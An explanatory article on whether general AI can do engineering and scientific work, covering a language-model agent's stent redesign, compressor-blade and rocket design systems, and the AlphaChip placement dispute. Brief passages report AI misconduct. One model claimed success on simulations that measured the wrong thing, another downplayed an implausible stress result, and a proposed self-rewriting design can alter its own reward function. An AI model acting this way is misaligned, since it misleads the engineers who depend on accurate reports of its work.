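# Can general AI do the work of engineers, scientists, workers and artists?

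## What is claimed, and what would count as evidence

General artificial intelligence, or general AI, is an AI system that can do most kinds of intellectual work rather than just one. Researchers also call it artificial general intelligence (AGI). People disagree about whether any existing system qualifies. The strongest models on sale today partly approximate it. A single model can write software, summarise a contract and describe an X-ray, though not equally well.

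Since the 1950s, researchers have predicted that general AI would design machines, make scientific discoveries, handle physical objects through robots, do paid jobs and create art. Evidence for one of these five claims may be weak evidence for another. An engineer can test a bracket by loading it until it bends, but a scientist who infers a law from data has to wait for new data to test it. A robot has to deal with friction and breakage, which a system working in text does not. Paid work also involves clients who change their minds, and no instrument can measure whether a work of art is good.

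### Where the claim comes from

The mathematician I. J. Good made the best-known argument for the engineering claim in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could then design an even better one, and so on, leading to what he called an "intelligence explosion".

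Good's argument is valid, but its conclusion depends largely on how he defines the machine. A machine that beats everyone at every intellectual activity also beats them at design, if design is entirely intellectual. But engineers spend much of their time building prototypes and watching them fail in ways that nobody had written down. Good recognised part of this. He said his machine would need senses and motors, and would learn from experience through reward and punishment, much as a child does. He also thought that people might ask it for "fine prose and poetry at high speed", so the claim included art from early on.

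Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, made the claim about paid work when he wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Wikipedia's *Artificial general intelligence* dates the sentence to 1965, but Muehlhauser (2016), who traced early AI forecasts to their sources for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, found it in a text from 1960. The forecast failed on either date. Simon was more careful in the surrounding sentences, where he separated what machines could do from what employers would have them do. Under comparative advantage, a task goes to whoever is relatively better at it, so a manager who types faster than her secretary still hands over the typing if her lead in management is larger. Simon expected people to keep jobs in rough surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment, and some service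 jobs that depend on meeting someone face to face.

Langlois (2002) extended the economic point in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*. He argued that, whatever the limits of AI turn out to be, it will still make sense to build narrow machines and leave judgement in ambiguous situations to people. If he is right, the number of jobs that machines have taken is a poor measure of what machines can do.

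Simon had already set a deadline for the science and art parts in 1957. He predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics valued. The economics blog Conversable Economist (2020) reprints his list. The chess forecast came true in 1997, thirty years after its deadline, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue could only play chess, which would have puzzled some of the early researchers. According to a history that Muehlhauser quotes, they believed that understanding great chess playing would mean understanding the core of human intellectual behaviour.

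OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, defines AGI in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *OpenAI redefines its mission* (heise online, 2026) dates the charter to 2018. A system that does well only with an expert's help would not qualify, because it is not autonomous. But a system could qualify without being able to practise many trades, since it has to outperform humans only at "most" work. The definition also gives little weight to a theorem or a poem that nobody would pay for. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, restated the mission in *Our principles* (2026) without defining AGI.

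Hein and Condat, in *Can Machines Design?*, went further than Good in one respect, because they described a mechanism. They started from the Gödel machine, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical plan for a program that rewrites itself. The program has a utility function, which is the total reward it expects to collect from now on:

u(s, e) = E[ Σ r(τ) | s, e ]

Here, s is the state of the machine, e the state of its environment and r(τ) the reward at time τ. A theorem prover inside the program searches for a proof that u would be higher with a given rewrite than without it, and the program makes the rewrite only once it has the proof. In Hein and Condat's version, the program generates designs, which could be anything from poems to spacecraft, and gets feedback from a virtual test environment or from real prototypes. It can also rewrite the rules it designs by.

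They built nothing and left a proof of concept to future work. The proof in the plan concerns only u, so if u rewards the wrong thing, the machine's proofs will lead it to the wrong design. The plan also lets the machine modify u.

### Once, reliably, or someday

Someone who says that AI can design a part may mean that a system has done it once, that a system does it reliably, or that a future system could do it. Each of these claims needs different evidence, but writers often switch between them without saying so.

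One documented success shows that a machine can do a task, but it is very little evidence of how often the machine would succeed. If a system succeeds in the only trial anyone ran, that result rules out only success rates below 5% at the usual 95% confidence level. The evidence is usually even weaker, because developers choose which trials to publish.

Evidence also requires that someone saw the machine do the work. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach described in *Life* magazine how a robot, Shakey, hurried from office to office. Muehlhauser collected the replies to this account. Bert Raphael, a researcher who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that the laboratory had been changing computer systems during the visit and "never demonstrated anything for him". The historian Daniel Crevier wrote that Shakey could barely negotiate a straight corridor.

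Showing that a system is reliable requires counting its attempts and failures on tasks that weren't chosen because it had already succeeded at them. Reliability matters more as jobs get longer. If errors are independent, a system that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes a fifty-step job without a mistake about 60% of the time, and a two-hundred-step job about 13% of the time. A system that detects and corrects its own mistakes will do better.

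No count can establish the claim about future systems, since those systems do not exist. That claim needs a trend and some reason to think it will continue past the obstacles that stopped the present system. The computer scientist Danny Hillis visited MIT's AI laboratory in 1974 and found the field growing explosively. Muehlhauser quotes him as saying that a few years later "the simple demonstrations turned out to be just that", and the methods did not seem to work on larger problems. His experience is a reason to be cautious about demonstrations, but it cannot be used to forecast how today's methods will do, because they are different.

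### What an agent does, and why it needs a verifier

A specialised AI is a system that engineers build and train for one kind of problem, such as predicting protein structures or placing the parts of a chip. They decide beforehand what form the question and answer will take and how the answer will be scored. The developers of a language model decide much less in advance. They train it to predict text, and usually images too, and then train it further to follow instructions and reason, so a new task may need only a new description.

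On its own, a language model only produces text. It becomes an agent when software runs it in a loop. The model reads the task and writes a proposed action, such as a command that starts a simulation. The software carries out the action and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The model then writes another action based on that result, and the loop continues until the model writes that the task is finished or reaches a limit on time or money.

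The software around the model, which engineers call the harness, supplies the tools, memory and limits. The model usually stays the same throughout a run, and new information is stored in the accumulated text. The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) described something close to this, a machine that observes the results of its own behaviour and modifies its programmes to better achieve some purpose, which he thought possible in the near future.

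The loop is of little use without a verifier, meaning some way to tell good results from bad ones. The verifier may be a simulation, a proof checker, a laboratory test or a human judge. Suppose an agent solves a problem in 2% of its attempts. Over 200 independent attempts, the chance of at least one right answer is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%, and a perfect verifier would identify any right answer. Without a verifier, the user would have 200 answers, about four of them right, and no way to tell which.

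Real verifiers make mistakes. If this one wrongly passes one bad answer in a hundred, about two of the 196 bad answers will pass along with the four good ones, so about a third of the answers that pass will be wrong. Revision can make this worse, because an agent that keeps changing its design to raise its score will tend to find designs that score too high in the simulation. Hein and Condat's machine has the same problem with u.

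Researchers call a series of experiments a closed loop when the results of each experiment determine the next. A closed loop may still include people who carry samples or repair pumps. The distinction between general and specialised systems can also be unclear in practice, because a general agent can use a specialised system as a tool. Someone then has to work out which of them solved the problem.

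### Four questions to put to a case

How far a demonstration supports any of the five claims depends mostly on the answers to these questions:

- What did people give the system?
- What was new in the output?
- What checked the result?
- What did people still do?

In an invented example, a school wants a quieter ventilation fan. An engineer gives an AI agent the drawings of the current fan and a program that simulates airflow and noise, and lets it run forty simulations. The agent's twelfth design is almost silent because its blades hardly move any air, so the engineer adds a minimum airflow to the requirements. The thirty-first design spaces the blades unevenly, and the simulated noise falls by 6 decibels. A technician prints the fan and installs it in the school's duct, where the noise falls by 3 decibels.

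The agent had a lot to start with, including a working fan and a simulator. Uneven spacing was new to this fan, but manufacturers already use it elsewhere to break up a fan's whine, and the model's training text very likely covered it. The simulator checked the designs during the search, and a microphone test checked the final one afterwards. The microphone test is the more reliable evidence. People chose the problem, caught the bad requirement and made the fan, so it would be an overstatement to say that AI invented a silent fan. Still, the agent found a design that met the requirements, and no engineer had to work through the thirty designs before it.

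Novelty is often the hardest of these to establish. Good noted that a chess program could beat a grandmaster with an opening trap that somebody had stored in it, which he called "a hollow victory". He proposed shuffling the pieces on the back rank before each game, so that memorised openings would be useless while the principles of the game stayed the same. Testing a language model on problems written after its training data ends serves a similar purpose.

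The human share of the work can be compared with what the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider expected in a 1960 paper that Muehlhauser quotes. People would set the goals, formulate the hypotheses, determine the criteria and perform the evaluations, while computers did the routine work in between. In the fan example, the agent has taken over the hypotheses and the simulator most of the evaluation, but the engineer still sets the goals and criteria. In *Built for broad benefit*, OpenAI still expects "deciding what is worth doing" to be a key role for people in the long term.

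### Lovelace's objection

Ada Lovelace raised an objection to the whole idea before electronic computers existed. Her *Notes by the Translator* (1843) discussed the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She warned readers not to exaggerate its powers, writing that it had no pretensions to originate anything and could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform. By her argument, the idea of uneven spacing in the fan would belong to the engineers whose writings went into the model.

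Turing gave several answers, some better than others. He agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that Lovelace had described the evidence available to her but had not shown that machines could never be original. He added that the Analytical Engine was universal, so with enough storage and speed it could imitate any digital machine that did originate things. He answered the complaint that machines never do anything really new by asking who could be certain that their own original work had not grown from a seed that a teacher planted.

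Turing's best-known answer is that machines took him by surprise "with great frequency", largely because he had calculated too hurriedly what they would do. He expected a critic to say that the surprise came from a creative act in his own mind and reflected no credit on the machine. He replied that surprise takes the same creative act whether its source is a machine, a book or another person. That is fair, but a machine can surprise people without being original. Later in the same paper, Turing mentions a small program of his on the Manchester computer that answered one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to predict its replies, though nobody would call them original.

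Turing had a better argument, which he gave less room. He wrote that a mind presented with a fact does not see all its consequences at once, though people assume it does. Working out those consequences can therefore be a discovery even when the starting facts already fixed the answer. In chess, for example, the rules determine which moves are good, but finding them still takes enormous labour. *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay Its Designer?*, by the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, took up the same issue in the 1950s. Chess programs have long since beaten the people who wrote them. Ashby's broader question was whether a machine can exhibit more design than its designer put into it.

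Lovelace's remaining objection is partly about facts. The decisive idea may have come from the instructions, the training text or a hint that a colleague typed halfway through, and a full record of the run can show at least whether it came from the instructions or the hint. The rest is a dispute about whether a machine that reaches a new idea by calculation can be said to "originate" it, which can't be settled by testing a fan or a theorem.

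## A language model redesigns a medical stent

The ventilation fan was an invented example, but Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026) ran a very similar experiment on a real design in *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*. They asked GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose language model, to improve a magnesium stent using up to fifteen simulations. The agent lowered the strain in the stent's most heavily strained bends by 32%, and the calls to the language model cost $19. Nobody has made the new stent, so the result shows only what a general model can do with a simulator.

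### The part and the load

A stent is a small tubular scaffold that holds a narrowed blood vessel open. A laser cuts this one from a thin-walled tube 16 mm across and 39 mm long, leaving five rings of zigzag struts joined by eight short links. A crimping tool squeezes the stent onto a balloon until it is about 10 mm across, a catheter carries it to the narrowing, and the balloon expands it to about 23 mm. When the balloon deflates, the stent springs back slightly but must stay wide enough for blood to pass.

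Most of the deformation happens at the zigzag's sixty bends, called crowns. Magnesium dissolves in the body over time, but its alloys are much less ductile than those in permanent stents. Whether the stent is damaged as it opens therefore depends largely on the strain at the crowns, meaning how far the metal there permanently stretches or compresses.

The team calculated this strain with a finite-element simulation, which divides a part into small pieces to predict how it deforms under load. The commercial program Abaqus splits the stent into about 37,000 brick-shaped elements and solves for the corner positions at which the forces balance. For a stiff bracket under a light load, this requires solving one set of linear equations. The stent is harder to simulate because its struts rotate through large angles, its metal deforms permanently, and the balloon touches new places as it expands.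 Abaqus therefore applies the expansion in small steps and solves the equations again at each one, which takes about two hours per design on one processor core.

The objective, Q, is the 90th percentile of the sixty crown strains after the balloon is removed, so only six crowns have a strain higher than Q. Each crown's strain is the average over its five most strained elements. The original stent has a Q of 0.1604, and lower is better. The team did not use the single most strained spot because the strain there depends heavily on how the program happens to draw the mesh.

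As with the fan that moved no air, a stent could score well by failing at its job. The team therefore set limits:

- The inner diameter after springback must be at least 21.249 mm, which is 0.01 mm less than the original's.
- The stent may shorten by at most 1.3605 mm as it expands, which is 0.03 mm more than the original does.
- The volume of metal may not exceed the original's 229.19 mm³.
- The stent may be at most 41 mm long before it expands.

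The shortening limit is in millimetres rather than a percentage because, in early trials, two of three proposals lengthened the stent, which lowers the percentage without improving anything.

### Why fifteen simulations are so few

The agent could set about 1,650 values. A few apply to the whole stent, such as the width of the struts and the length of the straight legs between crowns. Most of the others describe smooth bumps on the edges of single crowns. At an angle φ from the crown's tip, a bump moves the edge by

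a(1 − t²)³, with t = (φ − φ₀)/Δ

where φ₀ is the centre of the bump, Δ its half-width and a the amount of metal it adds, or removes if a is negative. The formula applies where t is between −1 and 1, and the bump fades out at both ends without a kink. Each of the sixty crowns can have six bumps, and each bump takes four values (these three and a choice of inner or outer edge), which makes 1,440 values for the bumps alone.

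Classical optimisation methods struggle with this many values. A simplex method starts by testing one more design than there are values, which here means 1,651 simulations before its first informed step. At two hours each, run one after another, they would take about 138 days. The limit was fifteen simulations, including that of the original stent.

Bayesian optimisation needs fewer trials because it fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to pick the next design. But even the smallest published tests of versions designed for many values use 50 to 500 evaluations. Engineers can sometimes calculate how the result depends on every value at once, using roughly as much computing as one extra simulation. However, no off-the-shelf tool does this for a chain of steps that rebuilds the geometry, draws a new mesh and then simulates yielding and contact. In practice, an engineer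 would choose perhaps four of the shared values and leave the rest unchanged.

### From design file to next round

The agent began with a long message that described the stent, the simulation, the objective, the limits and the results for the original design. It then worked through the same steps in every round:

1. The agent writes a design file, a short text file listing the values that differ from the defaults.
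2. A free check, available up to sixty times, applies the geometric rules, builds the solid shape in a computer-aided design (CAD) program and reports its volume and length.
3. The agent submits one to three designs that have passed the check, with its reasons and its predictions of the results.
4. Abaqus draws a new mesh for each design and simulates the expansion and springback.
5. A script scores each design and returns tables of strain for every crown, link and ring, under the names that the design file uses for them.
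6. The agent studies the full results with its own Python programs, looks at plots it has drawn, and writes the files for the next round.

No person intervened during the run. The first round compared three different ideas.

| Main change | Predicted Q | Simulated Q | Limit broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer legs and thinner struts | 0.146 | 0.1359 | Inner diameter |
| Wider crown tips and shorter legs | 0.148 | 0.1667 | Shortening |
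| Metal moved along the edges of every crown | 0.141 | 0.1212 | Shortening |

All three designs broke a limit in the agent's instructions, but the third, the best of the first round, cut Q by 24%, three quarters of the eventual gain. Starostina and colleagues reasonably count it as valid under a looser limit when they compare methods, because just rebuilding and remeshing a design can change its shortening by more than the official tolerance.

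The agent kept the third idea and lengthened the legs, first by 13% and then by 21%, which brought the shortening back within bounds. In the last two rounds, it mostly adjusted individual crowns by one or two hundredths of a millimetre. Its thirteenth design reached a Q of 0.1085, 32% below the original, and met every limit on the strictest reading, though its inner diameter was only 0.003 mm within the limit. Excluding the crowns next to the simulation's supports, the most strained crown and the most strained element also improved by 32%, so the gain does not depend on the choice of a 90th percentile.

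To find out how much of such a gain could come from chance effects of the mesh, the team rebuilt four designs with struts 0.001 mm thinner. Q changed by at most 0.003, far less than the improvement of 0.052.

The new design works because it spreads the bending across each crown. In the original stent, the crown tips are almost a fifth narrower than the struts, so each crown bends mostly at its tip. The agent added 0.11 mm of metal at the tip of every crown without a link and removed metal from the shoulders on either side. It attributed the gain to "spreading crown bending, not simply thinning struts".

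The 19 dollars covered thirty calls to the language model, but not the computing, the Abaqus licence or the engineers' time. Calls in pilot sessions during development had cost another 29 dollars.

### How an industrial optimiser did

The team compared the agent with Tosca, a shape optimiser that engineers use in industry. After each simulation, Tosca moves the nodes on the surface of the mesh (about 17,600 on this stent) to even out the stress. It needs only one simulation per step, however many nodes there are. But its steps are small, and it cannot directly make the legs longer because it reshapes a mesh rather than a CAD model.

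Starting from the original stent, Tosca lowered Q by 10% within three simulations and found nothing better in the other twelve. Stress kept falling on the surfaces it could move, but strain built up in small patches it could not move, next to the links and supports.

The comparison favoured the agent, which could read its score directly. Tosca's target was a stress rather than Q, and it had no information about the limits on diameter and shortening. The team ran Tosca on standard settings. Two set-ups with targets closer to Q did no better than the original stent, but Starostina and colleagues accept that an expert might well get better results from Tosca.

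A second, more informative Tosca run started from a design that GPT-6 Astra had proposed in a single reply, with uniform struts and no narrowing at the tips. That design had lowered Q by 7.5%. Tosca lowered Q by a further 14%, or 12% when the team measured it on fresh meshes, and ended 20% below the original. So Tosca could refine this stent once something else had corrected its proportions. It also thinned the legs and moved their metal to the crowns, an improvement the agent could not make because its design files tied the width of a leg to the width of its crown. The agent put independent leg widths first when it listed the changes it had been unable to express.

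### A check in a more detailed model

The two-hour simulation doesn't model damage or crimping, which bends the crowns in the opposite direction before the balloon opens them. Dirk Steglich, a colleague at the same German research centre who had supplied the original stent, ran one of the agent's designs through his own, more complete simulation, which the agent had no access to. His simulation follows the stent through crimping and expansion and tracks the tiny voids that form in the metal before it fails. One run took 17 hours for the original stent and 39 hours for the agent's design.

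The tested design came from the pilot sessions. Its Q was 25% lower than the original's in the simple simulation, and the corresponding strain was 14% lower in the detailed one. The advantage shrank under the stricter test, as the fan's did when it went into the duct, but it remained clear. At full expansion, the new design's most damaged spot had 63% less damage than the original's.

The detailed simulation also revealed drawbacks that Q does not measure. The new design needed about 16% more force to crimp, and neighbouring crown tips touched when it was fully crimped. Spreading the strain also damaged more of the metal, with 8.6% passing the point at which voids start to merge, compared with 7.0% in the original. In the alloy that Steglich used, both designs reached that point early in the expansion, the original at a diameter of 15.2 mm and the agent's at 16.1 mm. The agent's design is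 better than the original, but this is not evidence that it is good enough to implant. The design with the 32% gain has not gone through the detailed simulation.

### Did the model use the data?

Lovelace's objection suggests another reading of the result. Engineers have been optimising magnesium stents with finite element analysis since at least 2010, so GPT-6 Astra may have learned what a good stent looks like from its training text, and the simulations may only have confirmed it.

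This seems largely right for the first idea. In the early trials, the team asked the model for a design in a single reply, with and without the table of crown strains. It proposed the same kind of change both times, but about half as much of it without the table. The model could not use the numbers well without knowing that they described a stent. When the team kept all the numbers but replaced the physical descriptions with neutral names, the model proposed moving a link away from one of the points that hold the stent still in the simulation, which did not improve Q and made the stent shorten 66% more.

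The team tested the later rounds by replaying the run up to a chosen round and letting the agent continue from there. Two continuations received the real results, and two received results shuffled among crowns of the same kind, which kept the tables plausible but put the highest strains in the wrong places. An agent relying on memory alone would have continued in much the same way with either set of results.

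The team first ran this test after the opening round, when the agent had to predict the three most strained crowns in each of its next six designs. With shuffled results, 14 of the 18 crowns it named were among the five most strained in the false tables, and only one was among the true five. With real results, 12 of the 18 were among the true five. The team repeated the test just before the best design, when the agent was correcting single crowns. The agent aimed its changes at the crowns that were truly most strained in both continuations with real data, but in neither with shuffled data.

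This is good evidence that the model read the results and acted on them, although two continuations of each kind are a small sample. The test does not measure how much of the 32% depended on the data. The team did not simulate the resulting designs, so we don't know how much worse the misled agent would have done. The crown-by-crown corrections, where the designs visibly followed the data, were also too small to change Q by more than the noise.

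The data also seem to have helped earlier. The agent said it meant its successful first-round design to move bending away from the strained zones it had found in the original's results. Its predictions also improved. Its error in predicting Q fell from 0.010 to 0.020 in the first round to no more than 0.0035 from the fourth round on, and its predictions of the inner diameter became accurate enough to bring the final design within 0.003 mm of the limit.

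### Smaller problems, where older methods catch up

The advantage shrinks when there are fewer values to set. Starostina and colleagues ran two simpler problems with similar budgets. The first, an example that comes with Tosca, is to reshape a hole in a flat plate to lower the peak stress at the hole's edge. The second is to choose four values for a single crown, drawn flat.

| Improvement over the starting design | Single crown | Plate with a hole | Stent |
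|---|---|---|---|
| Values the agent could set | 4 | Up to 26 | About 1,650 |
| Simulations, including the start | 13 | 15 | 15 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 8.6–15.4% | 27%, using two values | Not run |
| Tosca | Not run | 36% | 10% |
| Language models | 10.1–22.3% in complete sessions | 27–47% | 32% |

The team ran four language models on the plate problem three times each, and nine of the twelve runs beat Tosca, even though the problem suits it. Bayesian optimisation needed somebody to reduce the problem to two values first, the hole's height and width, so it could get no further than the best ellipse.

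On the single crown, the results were close. The best language-model session beat the best run of Bayesian optimisation. But the team had decided beforehand that a model had to beat the typical Bayesian run in at least two of three sessions, and only Kimi K3.1 Pro did. Ten of the twenty sessions ended early because they hit a spending limit or the model returned empty replies, and none of those ten improved the crown by more than 6.2%. For a problem with four values, an engineer might sensibly stay with Bayesian optimisation, which is cheap and runs to completion.

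Related studies found similar results. In one 2026 study that Starostina and colleagues cite, a language model was initially better than a classical method at calibrating an engineering simulator, but the classical method had caught up after about 15 evaluations. In another, an agent came within 1% of the best design for a building's energy system after about 20 simulations, while the best classical method needed about 190.

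### What people had decided beforehand

A sceptical engineer could say that people did most of the designing. They chose five rings, twelve crowns per ring and eight links, which the agent could not change. They defined Q and the limits. They also wrote the geometry parametrisation, the code that turns a list of values into a stent, and its rules excluded most shapes that nobody could build. Every new part would need its own parametrisation.

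The search was also smaller than the figure of 1,650 values suggests. The agent set up to about 1,200 of them in a single design, but it gave most crowns one of two or three shapes and copied each shape around the stent. Such a design takes only 27 to 40 values if each shape is written out once. A classical optimiser could probably have worked on those values if someone had supplied them.

But somebody would have had to choose them, and in this run the agent did. It decided which crowns should share a shape, changed that grouping in response to the results, and moved from large changes to small ones without being told to. Engineers normally make these decisions before they hand a problem to an optimiser. The agent also contributed to the parametrisation. In the pilot sessions it listed reinforced crown shoulders and other inner curves among the changes it could not express, and the team added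 the edge bumps in response. The final run started without any results from those sessions, but its parametrisation included the edge bumps.

People also wrote the simulation set-up, partly by choice. The team asked six language models to set up a simple study of a stretched bar from a plain description, and five produced a working study in most of their sessions. Qwen 3.5 succeeded in one of nine sessions. In three others, it reported success with a simulation that ran but measured the wrong thing, such as a bar under no load.

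The evidence about the stent is still limited. GPT-6 Astra was the only model that worked on it, in one development run and one clean run, so nobody knows how much the result would vary. The starting design came from an openly published research stent, and a current commercial product would probably leave less room for improvement.

### A compressor blade that should have raised an alarm

*TurboAgent* (Du, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that designs blades for compressors, which squeeze the air in jet engines and gas turbines. The language model, DeepSeek V3.2, has a different role here, planning the work and passing it to specialised models. One generates blade shapes described by 21 values, and another predicts their performance in milliseconds. Conventional simulations of airflow and stress check the candidates.

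In an optimisation test, the system raised a blade's efficiency by 1.61% and its pressure ratio by 3.02%, as estimated by the fast prediction model that guided the search. Airflow simulations of 124 generated blades agreed well with the performance targets. Much of that agreement was due to the specialised models, which Du and colleagues had trained on a database of similar blades.

The full demonstration went wrong in a way that the paper does not discuss. The system compared four finalists and recommended a blade for which the verifier had calculated a peak stress of 10.6 gigapascals. The language model called this "high but manageable" instead of treating it as a warning. The titanium alloys common in compressor blades start to deform permanently at around 1 gigapascal. Either the blade would fail or the stress calculation was wrong, and an engineer would have stopped to find out which.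 Even the finalist that the system praised for its low stress was at almost 4 gigapascals.

### Rockets that flew

Engineers have built and tested some parts that agents helped to design. *RocketSmith* (Pak, Barkley and colleagues, 2026) used an agent based on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to design four 3D-printed hobby rockets about a metre long. The agent chose dimensions in a flight simulator, wrote programs that generated the parts, and estimated their weight with printing software. It then used the weights to correct the rockets' stability, which depends on how far the centre of gravity is ahead of the point where the air pressure acts.

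The language model left the calculations to these tools. Pak and colleagues chose this arrangement because language models in a 2025 benchmark started well at rocket design but levelled off below human experts when they had to improve a design from simulation results. The single stent run suggests that a newer model with fuller access to the results can do better at this.

All four rockets launched stably on 3 May 2026. Two carried altimeters, which recorded about 80% and 84% of the predicted height. Only two of the four landed fit to fly again. On the third, the charge that releases the parachute fired about four seconds late and the body broke apart. On the fourth, the parachute section never separated, and the rocket buried itself in the ground.

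People were involved throughout. One rocket was the 38th version its builder had made with the system. The engineers prepared the print files by hand, filled cracks with epoxy, assembled the rockets and designed several fittings in other software. The best-performing rocket also had the most human involvement. The flights show that an agent can produce the main structure of a working machine with an engineer's help. The failures happened in the recovery systems, which the flight simulation had not tested in any detail.

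Noyron, a specialised engineering model from the Dubai company LEAP 71, has designed more demanding hardware. It uses physics and engineering knowledge that its developers built in to turn performance requirements into printable rocket engines. The University of Sheffield, whose team helped with the tests, says Noyron designed a copper engine "autonomously without human intervention" and that the engine worked the first time it was fired. The university also says its engineers gave practical feedback during Noyron's development, so some of their experience went into the design. Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, reports that Noyron's aerospike, an engine whose exhaust flows around a central spike, also worked the first time. According to 3D Printing Industry's *LEAP 71 Tests AI-Generated 20 kN Methalox Rocket Engines*, two larger engines went from specification to firing in under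 three weeks.

Most of these accounts come from organisations that took part, and none includes the number of designs that failed. A rocket engine that survives ignition has still passed a harder test than any simulated stent, but that test supports a claim about specialised AI. Noyron designs machines from rules that engineers wrote for that purpose, whereas the team that used GPT-6 Astra to redesign the stent did not train it for the task.

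## AI designs chips and algorithms

Google has used two very different AI systems to design parts of the machines that AI runs on. AlphaChip (2020) is a specialised AI that only arranges the blocks of a chip. AlphaEvolve (2025) uses a general language model to rewrite programs and keeps the versions that score best, much as the agent in the stent study built on its best designs. There has been a long dispute about AlphaChip, mostly over what its makers compared it with.

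### How AlphaChip arranges a chip

A chip design contains up to several hundred large blocks called macros, many of them memory, and often more than a million small logic cells. Engineers have to fit them all onto the chip while keeping the wires between them short, because long wires waste power and delay signals. There are far too many possible arrangements to try each one.

AlphaChip uses reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, describe the process:

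1. A program divides the chip into a grid and groups the small cells into clusters.
2. A neural network puts the macros onto the grid one at a time.
3. An older algorithm, which treats the wires as springs, finds positions for the clusters.
4. The software calculates the cost of the finished layout, and training adjusts the network to make low-cost layouts more likely.

In their tests, the cost was

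C = W + 0.5D + 0.5G

where W is an estimate of the wire length, D measures how tightly the components are packed and G how crowded the wires are. Google has released one public example, a processor core called Ariane with 133 macros. On this core AlphaChip reached W = 0.092, D = 0.509 and G = 0.829, so C = 0.761. The network gets only this one number as feedback on 133 decisions, so it needs a great many practice layouts. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) still lists this as a weakness of the method.

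Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021) presented the system, later named AlphaChip, in the *Nature* paper *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*. They claimed that in under six hours it produced layouts "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics". They also reported that it beat RePlAce, an academic placement program, and simulated annealing. Annealing starts from a complete layout and repeatedly moves and swaps blocks, sometimes accepting a worse layout so that it doesn't get stuck on one that no single change would improve. Google DeepMind later called AlphaChip's layouts "superhuman" in *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*.

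### What the critics and Google said

*Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (Markov, 2024) argued that the *Nature* paper did not support these claims. The *Nature* paper gave results for only five blocks, all from Google's AI chips (TPUs), and Google did not release the blocks. It did not identify the human designers or say how hard they had tried. The six-hour figure excluded the time AlphaChip had already spent training on twenty other blocks. The paper also reported better signal timing, although the cost function did not include timing and other software optimised the timing later. Google published code seven months after the paper, but key parts were missing.

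Markov repeated fraud allegations that a former Google employee had made in a lawsuit. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), who were defending their own work, denied them in *That Chip Has Sailed* and quoted a record in which the former employee told a Google investigator that he had no evidence of fraud. They also pointed out that Markov worked for Synopsys, which licenses competing software, and that he had co-written one of the two studies his article relied on. *Nature* investigated, had the original paper reviewed again and let it stand with an addendum.

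In their technical reply, Goldie and colleagues criticized an earlier test by Cheng's group in which AlphaChip had done badly. The group had not pre-trained the system, which Goldie and colleagues compared to testing a Go program that had never seen a game of Go. On Ariane, they said, an untrained network needed 48 hours to approach what a pre-trained one could do in six. They added that Cheng's group had collected practice layouts with 26 parallel processes instead of 512, stopped training too soon and used outdated chip technologies.

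These were reasonable objections, and Cheng and colleagues reran the tests to meet them. In the version of their assessment updated to November 2025, they started from the pre-trained network that Google had released in 2024. They used 256 parallel processes, doubled the recommended length of training and added designs in a 7-nanometre technology. They then put every layout through commercial software that routes all the wires, and measured the result. One of the nine test cases was BlackParrot, a four-core processor in an older 45-nanometre technology:

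| Method | Total wire length | Total timing violation | Computing used |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 33.2 m | 1,487 ns | 21,507 CPU-hours |
| Simulated annealing | 28.9 m | 3,013 ns | 896 CPU-hours |
| RePlAce | 26.9 m | 868 ns | 0.3 CPU-hours |
| Cadence's commercial placer | 23.1 m | 356 ns | 2.6 CPU-hours |
| Human experts | 25.9 m | 322 ns | Under 12 hours of work |

The timing violation is the total lateness of signals, and lower is better in every column. Annealing gave shorter wires than AlphaChip in seven of the nine cases, but AlphaChip had the smaller timing violation in a small majority of them. The commercial placer had the shortest wires in eight. On the larger processors, human experts beat AlphaChip overall in five of six cases.

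Pre-training mattered less than Google had said. On three versions of Ariane, a network trained from scratch reached a good layout about as quickly as a pre-trained one. But on a design with 532 macros, only the pre-trained networks learned anything useful, and annealing still did better than they did.

The cost function was a poor predictor of a layout's quality after routing. Cheng and colleagues ranked thirty good AlphaChip layouts of one design by cost and compared that order with their order after routing. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the agreement was 0.40 for wire length, 0.32 for power and 0.09 for the total timing violation. So once AlphaChip has found a reasonable layout, lowering the cost further does little to improve timing. The agent in the stent study had a better score to optimize, because the agent's gain shrank but remained in a more detailed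 simulation.

Google's best evidence for AlphaChip is that it uses the layouts in its own chips. Goldie and colleagues list 10 AlphaChip layouts in one generation of TPU, 15 in the next and 25 in the one after, and say the TPU team took a long time to trust them. A company is unlikely to put bad layouts into a multibillion-dollar product to defend a paper. This shows that the layouts were good enough to manufacture, and perhaps better than what Google's engineers would have drawn, but not that AlphaChip beats the best commercial software. Google says AlphaChip did so in a blind internal test in 2020, by 13 blocks to 4 against one product and 15 to 1 against another, but that software licences forbid publishing the comparison. Google did not provide benchmarks when Communications of the ACM asked for them. According to Cheng and colleagues, nobody outside Google had published a successful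 reproduction by November 2025.

Even by Google's account, AlphaChip does only one step of chip design. Engineers decide what the chip should compute and write the logic, and other software places the small cells and routes the wires.

### How AlphaEvolve searches for programs

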